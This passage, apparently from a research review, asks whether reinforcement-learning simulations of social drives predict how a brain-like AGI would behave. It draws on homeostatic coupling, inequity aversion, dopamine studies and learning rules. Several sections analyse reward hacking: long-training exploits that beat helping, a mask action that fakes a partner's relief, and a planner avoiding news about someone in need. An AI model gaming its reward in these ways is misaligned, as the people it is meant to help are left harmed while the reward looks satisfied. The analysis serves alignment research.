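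Short training runs may give little warning of a failure that appears in longer ones. Suppose an agent chooses among five moves at each step, and an exploit that earns more than helping requires one particular sequence of 12 moves. An agent that tries moves at random finds it on average once in 5¹², or about 244 million, attempts. Its chance of having found the exploit is about 0.01% after 30,000 attempts, 0.1% after 300,000 and 1.2% after 3 million. Researchers who trained ten agents at each of these lengths would have about an 87% chance of seeing no failures. After 3 billion attempts, nearly every agent would have found the exploit.

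Researchers can use agents that are too weak to find a 12-move exploit to estimate how long finding it would take. They can add exploits that need only 4, 6 or 8 moves and measure how long the agents take to discover each. The average number of attempts would be 625, then 15,625, then 390,625, increasing 25-fold with every two extra moves. Extending this trend to 12 moves gives the correct figure of 244 million, even though no agent has yet found the longer exploit. Discovery times follow a smooth trend, whereas the agents' behaviour stays the same until it changes suddenly.

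This only works for exploits that researchers can think of, and the forecast only holds for agents that explore in the same way. A planner with a good world model could use it to find a 12-move sequence after very few real attempts, so a threshold measured with PPO might be far too high for it. Researchers should repeat the measurement with agents that plan.

Researchers can also test a trend by setting aside their largest agents and predicting from the smaller ones how often the largest will help. Zheng and colleagues predicted scores this way, and the same could be done for behaviour. If the prediction fails for agents ten times larger than those used to make it, there is no reason to trust the trend at greater sizes. If it succeeds, the trend might reasonably be extended by another factor of ten, unless someone can write a policy that earns more reward by not helping.

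## Simulations of social drives

Some researchers have trained agents with reward functions that include concern for another agent and recorded the resulting behavior. These simulations come closest to testing Byrnes's proposal, but they use standard algorithms rather than his architecture, and most use only one algorithm.

### Feeding a hungry partner

Capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) simulates a minimal version of this situation with two agents, each either well fed or hungry. At each step, one agent, the Possessor, either eats or passes food to the other, the Partner, which cannot act. A well-fed agent that gets no food becomes hungry with probability 0.1 per step, and the episode ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps.

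The Possessor's reward is the fall in a quantity *D*, which measures bodily need:

$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1}), \qquad D = D_{\text{possessor}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$

An agent's own need is 0.05 when it is well fed and 3.00 when it is hungry, and β is a scaling constant. Coupled agents have *w* = 0.5, so the Partner's hunger counts half as much as their own. This resembles Sympathy Reward, except that the simulator supplies the Partner's true state. The other agents have *w* = 0. Within each group, only some agents could observe whether the Partner was hungry. The researchers trained 20 agents of each kind with PPO.

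Agents without coupling rarely passed food, even when they could see that the Partner was hungry. Coupled agents kept both themselves and the Partner alive. Those that could not see the Partner's state passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while those that could see it passed food mostly when the Partner needed it.

The same pattern appeared in two larger worlds. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor to a trapped Partner. In the other, both agents moved freely, but an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other brought food. All the networks were tiny. The parameter counts below are estimates from the layer sizes.

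| World | Units per layer (two layers) | Parameters, approximately | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat or pass | 16 | 2,300 | 25,000 |
| Corridor | 32 | 9,000 | 1 million |
| Open field | 64 | 34,000 | 20 million |

Yoshida and Man conclude that perceiving a partner's need does not lead to helping unless the need also affects the agent's own motivation. That is true of their agents, but it depends on an unusual feature of the reward. The reward comes only from a fall in need, so a well-fed agent gains nothing by living longer. The uncoupled agents therefore lost no reward by letting the Partner starve, although this ended the episode for both. Suppose the Possessor instead received a reward of 1 for every step it spent well fed. Passing food to a hungry Partner would then reduce its reward by 0.1 on average but prolong the episode by about 20 steps, so a completely selfish agent would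 have a good reason to help.

The coupling strength needed for helping also depends on the learner. When the Partner is hungry and the Possessor is not, passing food lowers *D* by 2.94*w* at once, but there is a 10% chance that the Possessor's own need rises by 2.94. An agent that considers only the next step will therefore help only if *w* is above 0.1. A far-sighted agent also considers that it can eat again right afterwards, while the Partner will stay hungry until somebody feeds it. That agent does better by helping at any *w* above roughly 0.01. With *w* = 0.05, only the far-sighted agent would help, although both have the same drive. Yoshida and Man tested only 0.5, which is well above both thresholds.

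In the open field, either agent could have the next accident, so uncoupled agents might have benefited from a habit of rescuing each other, but they did not learn one. An algorithm such as LOLA, which takes the other agent's learning into account, might have learned this habit without any coupling.

### Guilt and envy

Coupling makes an agent care how its partner is doing. Another approach is to make it care how the two compare. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents this reward:

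$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\,0)$

Here *r* is the ordinary reward from the game, *N* is the number of agents, and *e* is a running total of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade. The α term punishes an agent for being behind others, and the β term punishes it for being ahead. The paper loosely calls these envy and guilt. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which makes the penalty for being behind a hundred times larger than the penalty for being ahead by the same amount.

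Five agents played each of two games on a grid. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, so each agent does best if the others do the cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, agents can fine one another. The agent that imposes the fine loses 1 point, and its target loses 50.

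All the agents learned by A3C, a model-free actor-critic method that here combined the experience of 24 copies of each agent. Agents with neither guilt nor envy failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with guilt learned to cooperate, with two of them cleaning regularly, but envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy helped a lot, even when only one of the five agents had it.

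Envy produced cooperation by leading agents to fine each other. Suppose one agent is 10 points ahead and the other four are level. An envious agent loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 points from envy at that step. If it fines the leader, it loses 1 point for the fine and another 3.75 from envy of the other three, who are now 1 point ahead of it. But it no longer envies the leader, so it ends up 7.75 points better off. By the same calculation, an immediate fine leaves the agent better off whenever the leader is more than 3.8 points ahead. Agents that took too many apples were fined and learned to hold back. But Hughes and colleagues describe this cooperation as grossly inefficient, because the fines destroyed so much of what the group had earned.

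Neither term gives an agent any reason to want others to do well, since both are zero when everybody is starving equally. In a separate two-player game, envious agents pressed a button that removed the other player's apples, even though they gained nothing from it. In a similar game, guilty agents gave away some of their own apples. Byrnes would not give an AGI drives that reward other people's losses, but the Harvest result shows that such a drive can make a group look more cooperative.

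Whether guilt outweighs greed depends on how quickly the running total fades. An extra apple is worth 1 point. For an agent already ahead of everyone, it also adds 0.05 of guilt at the next count, and a gradually shrinking amount after that. If the total keeps 90% of its value at each step, the guilt adds up to 0.5 and the apple is still worth taking. If it keeps 98%, the guilt adds up to 2.5 and the agent should leave the apple. (These rates of fading are invented.)

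The timing of the punishment also mattered, since the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed it. They argue that guilt and envy work partly as an early warning, because A3C is bad at connecting an apple taken now with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, while the social punishment arrives immediately. A planner with a good world model could foresee the empty orchard without this warning, so the drives might make less difference to it in Harvest. In Cleanup, foresight would not remove the incentive to let others do the work, and a planner might be better at finding ways to do so.

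The guilty agents were also easy to exploit. Guilt led to cooperation only when a large proportion of the group had it. A single AGI with a guilt drive among people who lacked one would be in the position of the lone guilty agent, so we can infer little about it from the successful groups of five.

### Company without a social drive

Some social behaviour does not need a social drive at all. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, raised artificial fish in virtual copies of tanks that other researchers had used for young zebrafish. Each fish saw through a camera of 64 × 64 pixels and received no reward for food, safety or company. Its only reward was for being surprised:

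$r_t \propto \lVert \hat{x}_{t+1} - x_{t+1} \rVert^2$

In this formula, *x* is the network's compressed version of what the fish sees, and *x̂* is its prediction. The researchers tried four versions of this curiosity reward, which differed in what the network had to predict, and trained the policy with PPO each time. The policy network had two convolutional layers followed by two layers of 128 units, and training in the main experiment lasted 2 million steps.

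With all four rewards, the fish gradually began to swim together. McGraw and colleagues suggest that this happens because other fish are the least predictable things in the tank. In another experiment, they raised orange fish and blue fish in separate groups, then let each fish choose between a shoal of each colour. Most spent almost all their time with the familiar colour, whereas real zebrafish in a similar test spent about 62% of their time with it. Fish raised alone showed little or no preference, and cutting the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its strength weakened the preference.

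Averages hide large differences between individuals. *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) reports an earlier version of the experiment, which trained eight simulated fish for 1 million steps each. Five spent more than 90% of their time with the familiar colour and the other three spent between 55% and 63%, although all eight had the same reward and the same type of network.

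A researcher who measured only how close an agent stays to its companion could mistake curiosity for sympathy. An agent with a curiosity reward may stay close simply because the companion is hard to predict, and it would have no reason to relieve the companion's distress. A comparison with λ = 0, which removes the agent's sympathy but keeps its curiosity, would reveal the mistake.

The fish also stopped learning before the test. McGraw and colleagues froze the networks to imitate the critical periods of young animals, which they consider one of the conditions for curiosity to produce social behaviour. If the fish had kept learning, the familiar colour would presumably have become more predictable and the unfamiliar colour more attractive. Byrnes's AGI would learn for as long as it ran, so the experiment is weak evidence that curiosity would make it loyal to the people it grew up with.

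McGraw and colleagues speculate that evolution did not need to provide special mechanisms for learning to be social, because curiosity and reinforcement learning are enough. Lee, Wood and Wood's *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning*, from the same laboratory, applies both to chicks. But schooling and imprinting mostly require an animal to stay near others, so explaining them without a social drive does not explain compassion or pride, which Byrnes's drives are meant to explain. Carnegie Mellon University's *What a virtual zebrafish can teach us about autonomous AI* gives more weight to what is innate. It describes a simulated zebrafish with a different built-in drive to explore, and quotes the view that animal intelligence rests on "lots of biological priors".

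### aintelope and a sharing task for several learners

In 2022, three people in Hamburg responded to Byrnes's call for research into human social instincts by founding aintelope, a project to test his framework. They built a toy world with a simple RL agent and collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources. They wanted to show that a few instincts can produce complex behaviour in a single agent and to find out whether instincts shorten training. They then wanted to shape helpful behaviour in groups, ideally with agents that behaved as if they had values such as altruism or honesty.

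The *aintelope project update*, from early 2024, mentions experiments on fast learning and agent alignment but gives no experimental results. It mainly describes hackathons, software and plans. It also reports that volunteers did all the work until September 2023, when the Foresight Institute began to fund two members.

Pihlakas, one of the funded members, later published *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024, revised November 2025), which introduced a set of grid-world tests and was partly funded through aintelope. One test is especially useful because several algorithms attempted the same social task. Two agents share a 5 × 5 grid with a single food source that never runs out but feeds only one agent at a time. An agent gains points when it eats and when the other agent eats, and loses points for hunger and for moving.

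Pihlakas tested DQN, PPO and A2C, the model-free actor-critic method from the Craftax experiments. Each setup had 100 trials of about 1 million training steps each. The table gives average scores for some setups.

| Agent | Layout changes between episodes | Layout always the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −87.45 | −87.55 |
| DQN, fully connected network | −81.79 | −5.50 |
| DQN, two convolutional layers | −87.34 | −29.75 |
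| PPO, fully connected network | −89.84 | −3.64 |
| PPO, fully connected, both agents share one network | −88.87 | −43.88 |
| PPO, two convolutional layers | −89.51 | −89.88 |
| A2C, fully connected network | −88.99 | −93.39 |
| Handwritten rules | 41.50 | 48.50 |

When the layout changed, no trained agent did much better than random moves, so those scores can't be used to compare how different learners respond to a reward for sharing. With a fixed layout, both the algorithm and the type of network made a large difference. PPO came close to zero with a fully connected network and did no better than chance with a convolutional one. A comparison of PPO and DQN using only convolutional networks would have suggested that DQN is far better at sharing, while one using only fully connected networks would have shown almost no difference.

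The handwritten rules scored much higher than any of these trained agents. By the check described earlier, the reward function allows good behaviour, but the trained agents did not learn it. A better learner would probably share more. But the scores do not show how much of the problem was a failure to share, because an agent that never found the food would also score badly.

Pihlakas mentions DQN experiments in which agents did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. An average score would hide those failures.

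These experiments do not yet test Byrnes's theory, because the algorithms have no Thought Assessors and the reward for sharing is behaviourist.

### From a hungry partner to a person

A newer version of the coupled agents is the best example for examining what transfer would require, because they have to infer how their partner is doing. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), each agent has an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network, identical in both agents, calculates from the agent's energy level. The Possessor learns to infer its own energy level from its own expression, then applies this decoder to the Partner's expression to estimate the Partner's energy level. Its reward uses this estimate in place of the true value.

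The researchers again used PPO, with 20 runs per condition. They also tried an untrained decoder with random weights. The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the corridor world, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Where the Possessor uses the decoded estimate | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Reward only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
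| Observation and reward | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

So a small PPO agent whose reward depends on its estimate of a partner's hunger learns to feed the partner. For the same drive to make a learner that models other minds and plans ahead help a person, the following would have to be true:

1. The learner can recognise what the person needs.
2. The reward function reads the right concept in the learner's world model.
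3. The estimate keeps following the person's real condition when the learner looks for ways to lower it.
4. Lowering the need is what the person would want.
5. The drive stays strong enough beside the learner's other drives.

A more capable learner should recognise need more easily, but it would need a different method. The Possessor can use itself as a guide because both agents have identical bodies. An AGI has no human face or stomach, so it would have to learn about hunger by observing people. Its programmers would then have to connect the resulting concept to the reward function, and they could at least check the connection on people whose condition they know.

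The fourth condition is easy to meet in the corridor, where the Partner needs only food. It is much harder to meet with people, and it is the condition that fails in Byrnes's heroin-drip scenario. The fifth depends on weights that programmers can adjust, although they might not know which values to choose. We cannot check any of these conditions in an AGI that does not exist, which is the extrapolator's circle again. But we can ask which of them the simulation tested least.

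The third is the most likely to fail, because the simulation hardly tested it. The Possessor can change the Partner's expression only by feeding it. This may also explain why, in the table, agents with an untrained decoder still kept the Partner alive far longer than agents without coupling. A random decoder does not measure hunger, but feeding is the only action that can change its output. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and suggest it may be related to energy being a continuous variable in this world. If the lack of alternatives explains it, the agents' helpfulness is poor evidence that they estimated the Partner's need well.

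Now suppose that we add one action to the corridor world: the Possessor can put a smiling mask on the Partner, which makes the decoder report an energy level of 0, the ideal value. In this world, need is the square of the distance from the ideal, one portion of food adds 0.1 to energy, and the scaling constant is 100. If the Partner's energy is −0.5, the rewards are

$\text{feeding: } 100 \times 0.5 \times (0.5^2 - 0.4^2) = 4.5, \qquad \text{mask: } 100 \times 0.5 \times (0.5^2 - 0) = 12.5$

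Feeding can eventually yield the same 12.5, but it takes at least five trips along the corridor, and the Partner soon gets hungry again. The mask works immediately and needs no upkeep. A planner whose model included the mask would use it, as with the picture of a relieved face.

A learner that models other minds would know that the Partner behind the mask was hungry. In Byrnes's scheme, the reward responds to such thoughts as well as to a visible face, so the mask would bring no relief. This is an advantage over the decoder. But the learner's estimate can still go wrong when the person is out of sight. If its belief about an absent person is accurate on average, it gains nothing by staying away, because its reward is already as low as it should expect after a visit. If the belief drifts towards "probably fine" when no news arrives, staying away becomes rewarding, and a learner that can plan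 ahead can avoid news.

Researchers could measure this drift today. They could put a wall in the corridor world, give the Possessor a memory-based estimate of the hidden Partner's energy, and compare that estimate with the Partner's actual energy as it starves. They should test both PPO and an agent that plans, such as MuZero, and include the mask as an available action. If the planner's estimate stayed accurate and the planner kept carrying food past the wall, that would be some evidence for the weakest step in the argument for transfer.

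## Comparisons with animal and human learning

Animals and people are the only brain-like learners available to study, and they have innate drives. If a current algorithm given an animal's drives and experience behaved like that animal in new situations, it would be more reasonable to trust the algorithm's simulations of a brain-like AGI.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

The best-known match concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the firing of these neurons in monkeys with δ, the error term of temporal-difference learning (the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one).

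Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment, and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. Without discounting, δ takes these values:

| | Before learning | After learning | After learning, juice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Juice is due | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The monkeys' dopamine neurons behaved in much the same way. They fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned what the light meant, the neurons fired at the light instead. If no juice came, their firing dropped when it was due. PPO trains its critic with prediction errors of this kind, and Byrnes's valence predictor is also a critic, so the simulations and the brain may share this part of the learner.

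Some later evidence came from an algorithm that AI researchers had invented first. An ordinary value function stores only the average reward to expect, while distributional reinforcement learning stores the whole range of likely rewards. One way to do this is to keep many estimates that respond differently to good and bad surprises. If an estimate multiplies positive errors by α₊ and negative errors by α₋, and the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, it settles at

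$V = 10 \times \frac{\alpha_+}{\alpha_+ + \alpha_-}$

An estimate that gives nine times as much weight to good surprises as to bad ones settles at 9, and one that gives nine times as much weight to bad surprises settles at 1. Dabney and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, found a similar spread in mice. Some dopamine neurons responded to a medium-sized reward as better than expected, and others responded to the same reward as worse than expected.

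Other findings fit a single reward signal less well. Asterisk reports that a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre. When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the song it learned from an older bird. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. What the bird learns from the same note therefore depends on whether it is alone or singing to a mate, and a fixed reward for accurate singing would not reproduce this.

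### A rival account of dopamine

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to what came before it. Suppose a tone sounds ten times, a drop of sugar follows each time, and another 30 drops arrive without a tone. The probability that sugar follows a tone is 100%, but the probability that a tone came before a given drop is only 25%. An animal that has learned the second probability can still calculate the first by Bayes' rule: 0.25 × 40 rewards / 10 tones = 1. In this theory, called ANCCR, dopamine signals whether an event's causes are worth learning.

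Jeong and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had tested dopamine only where the two theories predict similar results. They designed eleven mouse experiments in which the predictions differ. The table shows four of these experiments.

| Situation | Prediction-error theory | ANCCR | Dopamine response in the mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mouse new to sugar gets drops at random times | Response to sugar shrinks with experience | Grows | Grew |
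| A drop follows an unusually long wait | Weaker response | Stronger | Stronger |
| The delay from tone to sugar rises from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the tone falls | Hardly changes | No significant change |
| Sugar stops following the tone | Response to the tone fades along with the licking | Outlasts the licking | Outlasted the licking |

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) gave the main reply in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that odour A led to water 75% of the time, then gave them extra water between trials. For one group the extra water came without warning, and for another it followed a new odour, C. In both groups, half of all the water now followed odour A, so a simple backward count gives the same result for each. Yet only the mice that got the extra water without warning licked less at odour A, and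 their dopamine response to it fell much more than the other group's.

Temporal-difference learning can explain this if the time between trials has a value too. The error when odour A arrives is the value of smelling A minus the value of waiting. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0 at first. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting to 0.3, the error at odour A halves. If odour C announces the extra water and gets the credit for it, the value of waiting stays low and the error at A hardly changes. But the result depends on how the model represents waiting. When Qian and colleagues gave waiting no value, the model predicted the same response to odour A in every group. When the model timed the whole interval perfectly, it wrongly predicted that the response would fall by similar amounts whether or not an odour announced the water. Recurrent networks they trained by temporal-difference learning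 developed a representation close to the best handmade one.

The dispute continues. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) supports Qian's group. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (January 2026) argues that the mice may have treated odours A and C as similar, so that every reward still followed a familiar kind of cue. In that case, ANCCR would also predict little change in the group with odour C. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* found that a causal model fitted dopamine measurements from rats better than a standard RL model did.

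Even if the prediction-error theory is correct, a simulated agent that uses the brain's error formula won't necessarily learn the same things, because the formula works on whatever the learner takes its situation to be. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* describes mice that had to infer the size of the reward in each block of trials from earlier rewards. Errors calculated from these inferred states matched the mice's dopamine activity better than errors calculated from the visible cue alone. A simulated agent that treats "companion out of view" as a single situation may therefore learn something different from an animal that keeps track of how the companion probably feels, even if both use the same formula.

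Dopamine may also affect behavior directly, not only through learning. In PPO, the error affects actions only by changing the network. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) reports that when extra rewards weakened a cue, the animals' responses followed the dopamine signal rather than the learned value.

### Ten times fewer rewards, equal learning

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) showed in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* that animals need fewer rewards to learn when the rewards are further apart. They taught two groups of 19 mice that a short tone predicted sugar, with about 60 seconds between trials for one group and 600 for the other. The first group needed an average of 94 trials to learn, excluding two mice that never did, and the second needed 8.8. Both groups took roughly an hour and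 a half of training, so removing nine out of ten rewards made no measurable difference to how long learning took. The number of trials needed also fell in proportion to the wait when mice learned to fear a shock.

Standard temporal-difference learning with a fixed learning rate does not reproduce this. With a rate of 0.02, its estimate of the tone's value reaches 84% of the correct figure after 90 trials but only 17% after nine. A programmer can fix the mismatch by raising the rate to 0.2 for the widely spaced trials, which gives 87% after nine. Burke and colleagues argue that a learner that looks backwards when it receives a reward explains the rule without such an adjustment.

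This matters when an agent has several drives. Suppose food arrives every minute and approval every ten minutes. With a fixed learning rate, the agent gets ten times as many chances to learn about food as about approval, and early in training it may seem to care little about approval. If the rule from the mice applied separately to each kind of reward, which is uncertain, a brain would learn about both equally fast. Researchers who stop training early could therefore mistake an effect of the agent's learning rule for a weak social drive.

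### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

A separate experiment tested what animals do when an innate drive becomes active for the first time. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever signalled that a tube would squirt water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Another signalled sugar water, and the third signalled nothing. The squirts came whatever the rat did. The rats learned to retreat from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

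After at least 50 pairings of the lever with salt, researchers used injections to mimic a severe lack of sodium in the rats, which had never experienced one. The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it came out, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any previous day, although intense saltiness had never tasted good to them. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change significantly, and they still ignored the third lever. When their sodium returned to normal, the salt lever became partly repulsive again.

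The rats changed their behaviour before they tasted the salty water again. A learner with one stored value per cue would have made the wrong choice, as the model-free agent did at the rewired lever. If training had left the learner's value for the salt lever at −1 and salty water was now worth +1, then with a learning rate of 0.1 the value would stay negative until the seventh new taste.

A better reward function doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes an RL agent whose reward depends on how far its body is from balance, much like the hungry agents that Yoshida and Man simulated. Such an agent gets the right reward when it tastes salt, but it doesn't update an ordinary stored value until then. Letting the agent observe its own sodium level might not help either if that level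 had never varied in training.

Several additions would let the learner switch at once. One is to store a separate value for each kind of outcome, as Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) propose in *Reward Bases*. The learner then weights these values by its current needs:

$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$

Here $V_i$ is the amount of outcome *i* that a situation predicts, and $m_i$ is how much the animal currently wants it. If the salt lever predicts one unit of salt, its value changes from −1 to +1 as soon as $m_{\text{salt}}$ does. The sugar lever and the blank lever predict no salt, so their values stay the same, which is roughly what happened in the rats.

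A world model would also work, because the learner could predict that salt follows the lever and evaluate the taste by its present needs. Another option is a successor representation, which stores how often each future situation is likely to follow the current one. The learner can then multiply these frequencies by new rewards. Millidge and colleagues prefer separate values partly because planning and successor representations seem to need a cortex, whereas fruit flies adjust to their needs without one.

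Robinson and Berridge use a model, set out in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which the animal's bodily state adds a term, log κ, to the learned value. If the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and κ rises from 1 to 20, the result is −2 + 3 = +1. Adding the same 3 to the blank lever's value would make it attractive too, so κ has to apply specifically to salt. The rat must therefore remember what the lever predicts, as well as how bad it was.

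All these learners pass the salt test but would differ on other tests. If someone reconnected the salt lever to the sugar supply while the rat watched, a learner with a world model could use this information immediately. Separate values and successor representations would be out of date until the learner had more experience or replayed what it had seen. Like separate values, Byrnes's Thought Assessors each predict a particular signal, but his Steering Subsystem could combine their predictions in more complicated ways than a weighted sum.

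The salt experiment is direct evidence against assuming that the same drive has the same effect in every learner. Suppose a programmer trains an agent beside a companion with the sympathy drive switched off, then switches it on. An agent with separate values may already have learned which lever relieves the companion's distress. If so, it would press that lever at once. A PPO agent with only one value would first have to discover that relief had become rewarding. Its slow start would poorly predict the behaviour of the agent with separate values, and presumably that of a brain.

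Rats are not always this flexible. Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier studies, rats in a new state of need did not work for salt until they had tasted it in that state. Approaching a cue and performing a learned action may therefore rely on different systems in the same brain. Dopamine also doesn't fully explain salt appetite. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, dopamine neurons responded to salt according to the animal's sodium balance, but blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of their main targets, had no effect on the appetite.

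### People who plan and repeat

People also combine different ways of choosing. Daw and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, used a two-step task. A participant first chooses between two symbols, here called left and right. Left leads to room A 70% of the time and to room B otherwise. For right, these probabilities are reversed. Each room offers another choice that may pay money, and the chances of payment drift slowly over time.

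The informative trials are those where an unusual transition leads to a payment. Suppose someone chooses left, lands in room B and wins. A model-free learner raises the value of left because that choice led to a win. A planner raises its estimate for room B. If that estimate rises by 0.1, the value of left rises by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the value of right by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so right becomes relatively more attractive. The participants showed both tendencies. Activity in the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, also reflected both kinds of value.

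It is unclear how much of this mixture comes from two separate systems. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* notes that people and animals show many intermediate patterns in this task, and that these patterns don't always agree with other measures of habit and goal-directed control. Animals also tend to repeat actions regardless of reward, which an experimenter could mistake for model-free learning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people given better instructions chose mostly like planners. Some of the apparent habit may therefore have been confusion about the task.

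If brains do combine stored and planned values, a learner that mixes them can behave differently from a learner that uses only one of them. In the earlier example, after the rewired lever began to hurt the companion, pressing it still had a stored value of 1 but a planned value of −1. A learner that gives planning a weight of *w* values pressing it at 1 − 2*w*, so it presses the food lever instead, worth 0.5, if *w* is above 0.25. When the lever works properly again, pressing it is worth 0.8 and looking at the picture of a relieved face is worth 0.95, but an agent that has never looked at the picture has a stored value of 0 for it. The mixed learner therefore values the picture at 0.95*w* and prefers it only if *w* is above about 0.84.

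With these invented payoffs, a learner with *w* = 0.5 behaves well in both situations, at least until exploration raises the stored value of the picture. Researchers who tested PPO and MuZero separately would not learn what a combination of habit and planning would do with the same drive.

### Learning rules in brains and networks

Most deep RL agents learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to calculate how much each connection contributed to an error. Neuroscientists have several reasons to doubt that the brain learns this way. The error has to travel back through connections whose strengths match the forward ones, and real neurons have no obvious way to keep the two matched. Backpropagation also needs one phase for using the network and another for correcting it, and the activity from the first phase has to be stored until the second. Finally, it assumes that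 neurons' activity stays fixed during the correction, but learning signals strongly affect activity in living brains.

These objections may not be decisive. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) proposes a circuit that learns continuously, without separate phases. Weak feedback makes it learn much as backpropagation does, while strong feedback pushes neurons towards target activity. The brain could therefore use something close to backpropagation, or something quite different.

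*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) argues for a different learning rule from backpropagation, called prospective configuration. The network first changes its activity to fit the correct answer, and only then changes its connections to preserve that activity. In the paper's example, a bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should lower its expectation of the sound without losing its expectation of the smell.

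A small network shows the difference. Let the sight of the river have strength 1 and activate one hidden neuron *h* through a connection $w_1$. The hidden neuron predicts the sound through $w_2$ and the smell through $w_3$. All three weights start at 1, so the bear fully expects both. Backpropagation lowers $w_2$, but it also lowers $w_1$, which both predictions share. Prospective configuration first finds the value of *h* that minimises

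$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(h - w_1)^2 + (0 - w_2 h)^2 + (1 - w_3 h)^2\right]$

The 0 and 1 are the actual sound and smell. The minimum is at *h* = 2/3. At that level of activity, the network would predict too little smell, so the rule raises $w_3$ and lowers the other two weights. The table shows the predictions after one update. The learning rates are 0.2 for backpropagation and 0.5 for prospective configuration, so that the expected sound falls by about the same amount in both.

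| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The same could happen to a sympathetic agent. Suppose the sight of a companion predicts both food and distress, and the food stops coming. Backpropagation might temporarily weaken the agent's expectation of distress as well, so the agent would be less likely to help, for a reason unrelated to its social drive. Prospective configuration should reduce this side effect.

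Song and colleagues compared the rules in situations that resemble animal learning. Prospective configuration did better when networks learned from one example at a time, had few examples, or alternated between classifying two sets of clothing pictures. Its advantage was especially large when the correct labels kept changing. It also earned more reward in three standard RL tasks. The gap widened in deeper networks. However, prospective configuration takes more computation on ordinary hardware because of the extra step of settling into the right activity.

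Prospective configuration also reproduced a pattern in human learning. In one experiment, people chose between two options and knew, or learned, that when one got better the other got worse. After an unrewarded choice, a brain signal of expected reward increased if they switched to the other option. They had apparently learned something about the option they had not chosen, whereas ordinary Q-learning would have changed only the value of the chosen one. A small network with one hidden neuron for "which option is better" showed the same increase when trained with prospective configuration, but not with backpropagation. The researchers had built the link between the options into the network's structure, so the result doesn't show that the rule would discover such a link in a network built without it.

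None of these experiments measured how goals generalise, that is, what an agent pursues when two features that always appeared together in training are later separated. They measured errors, forgetting, total reward and the fit to human or animal data. In the earlier example of the red door and the lever, the two rules would make identical changes, because that network has no hidden neurons whose activity could adjust, so the agent would be equally undecided between door and lever under either rule. In deeper networks, the rules could lead to different goals. Researchers could test this by training CoinRun agents with each rule and then moving the coin.

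### Learning a game by building a theory

People usually need far less practice than deep RL agents to learn a new video game. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) suggests that this is because people form a theory of the game. The paper introduces EMPA, an agent designed to do the same. EMPA writes a small program describing what kinds of objects there are, how they move, and what happens when they touch. It then explores to fill gaps in this theory and plans by using the program to simulate the results of possible actions.

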